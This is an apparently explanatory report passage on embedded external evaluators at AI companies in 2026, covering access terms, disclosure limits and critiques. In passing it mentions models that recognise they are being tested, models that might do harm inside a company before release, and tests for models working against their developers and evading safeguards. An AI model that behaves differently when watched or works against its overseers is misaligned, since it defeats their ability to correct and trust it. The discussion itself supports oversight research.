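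The trial is better suited to explaining a known behaviour than to proving that a model has no hidden objective. It accepts only claims that the evaluator can check on a set of examples, and its second requirement is a causal test that depends on a change in the model's outputs. A fault that never affects outputs would not produce that change, so the trial would need a different causal test to cover such faults.

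### Who may look inside?

By late 2026, the largest developers had begun to let outsiders work inside their companies. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had argued in May that evaluators need white-box access because models can recognise tests. In September, its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) added that testing only the finished model is too late for some risks, because a model may do harm inside the company long before release.

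The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks companies to admit several evaluators with different expertise. It says the evaluators should control what they publish, disclose what access they had and take no payment that depends on their findings.

The following table lists the main arrangements, as described by the companies and evaluators:

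| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Six staff with employee-like access |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from training, transcripts and monitoring records |
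| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets METR, an outside nonprofit, see the evidence and report its conclusions. OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators, including Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*; *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

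The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up a common reservation about giving evaluators access. An evaluator with the weights can still mistake a pattern found in any random network for a discovery. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

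Readers outside the company may also be unable to check what the evaluator saw. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw it remained uncertain. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but the same problems could affect a finding about a model's activations.

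In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the actual programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge. Goodfire is the only one of the four evaluators whose main task is to study model internals, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

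Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes a check on whether evaluators could detect a model reasoning about working against its developers. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from the resulting reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on access might keep Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. Apollo may say publicly which questions it couldn't answer and why.
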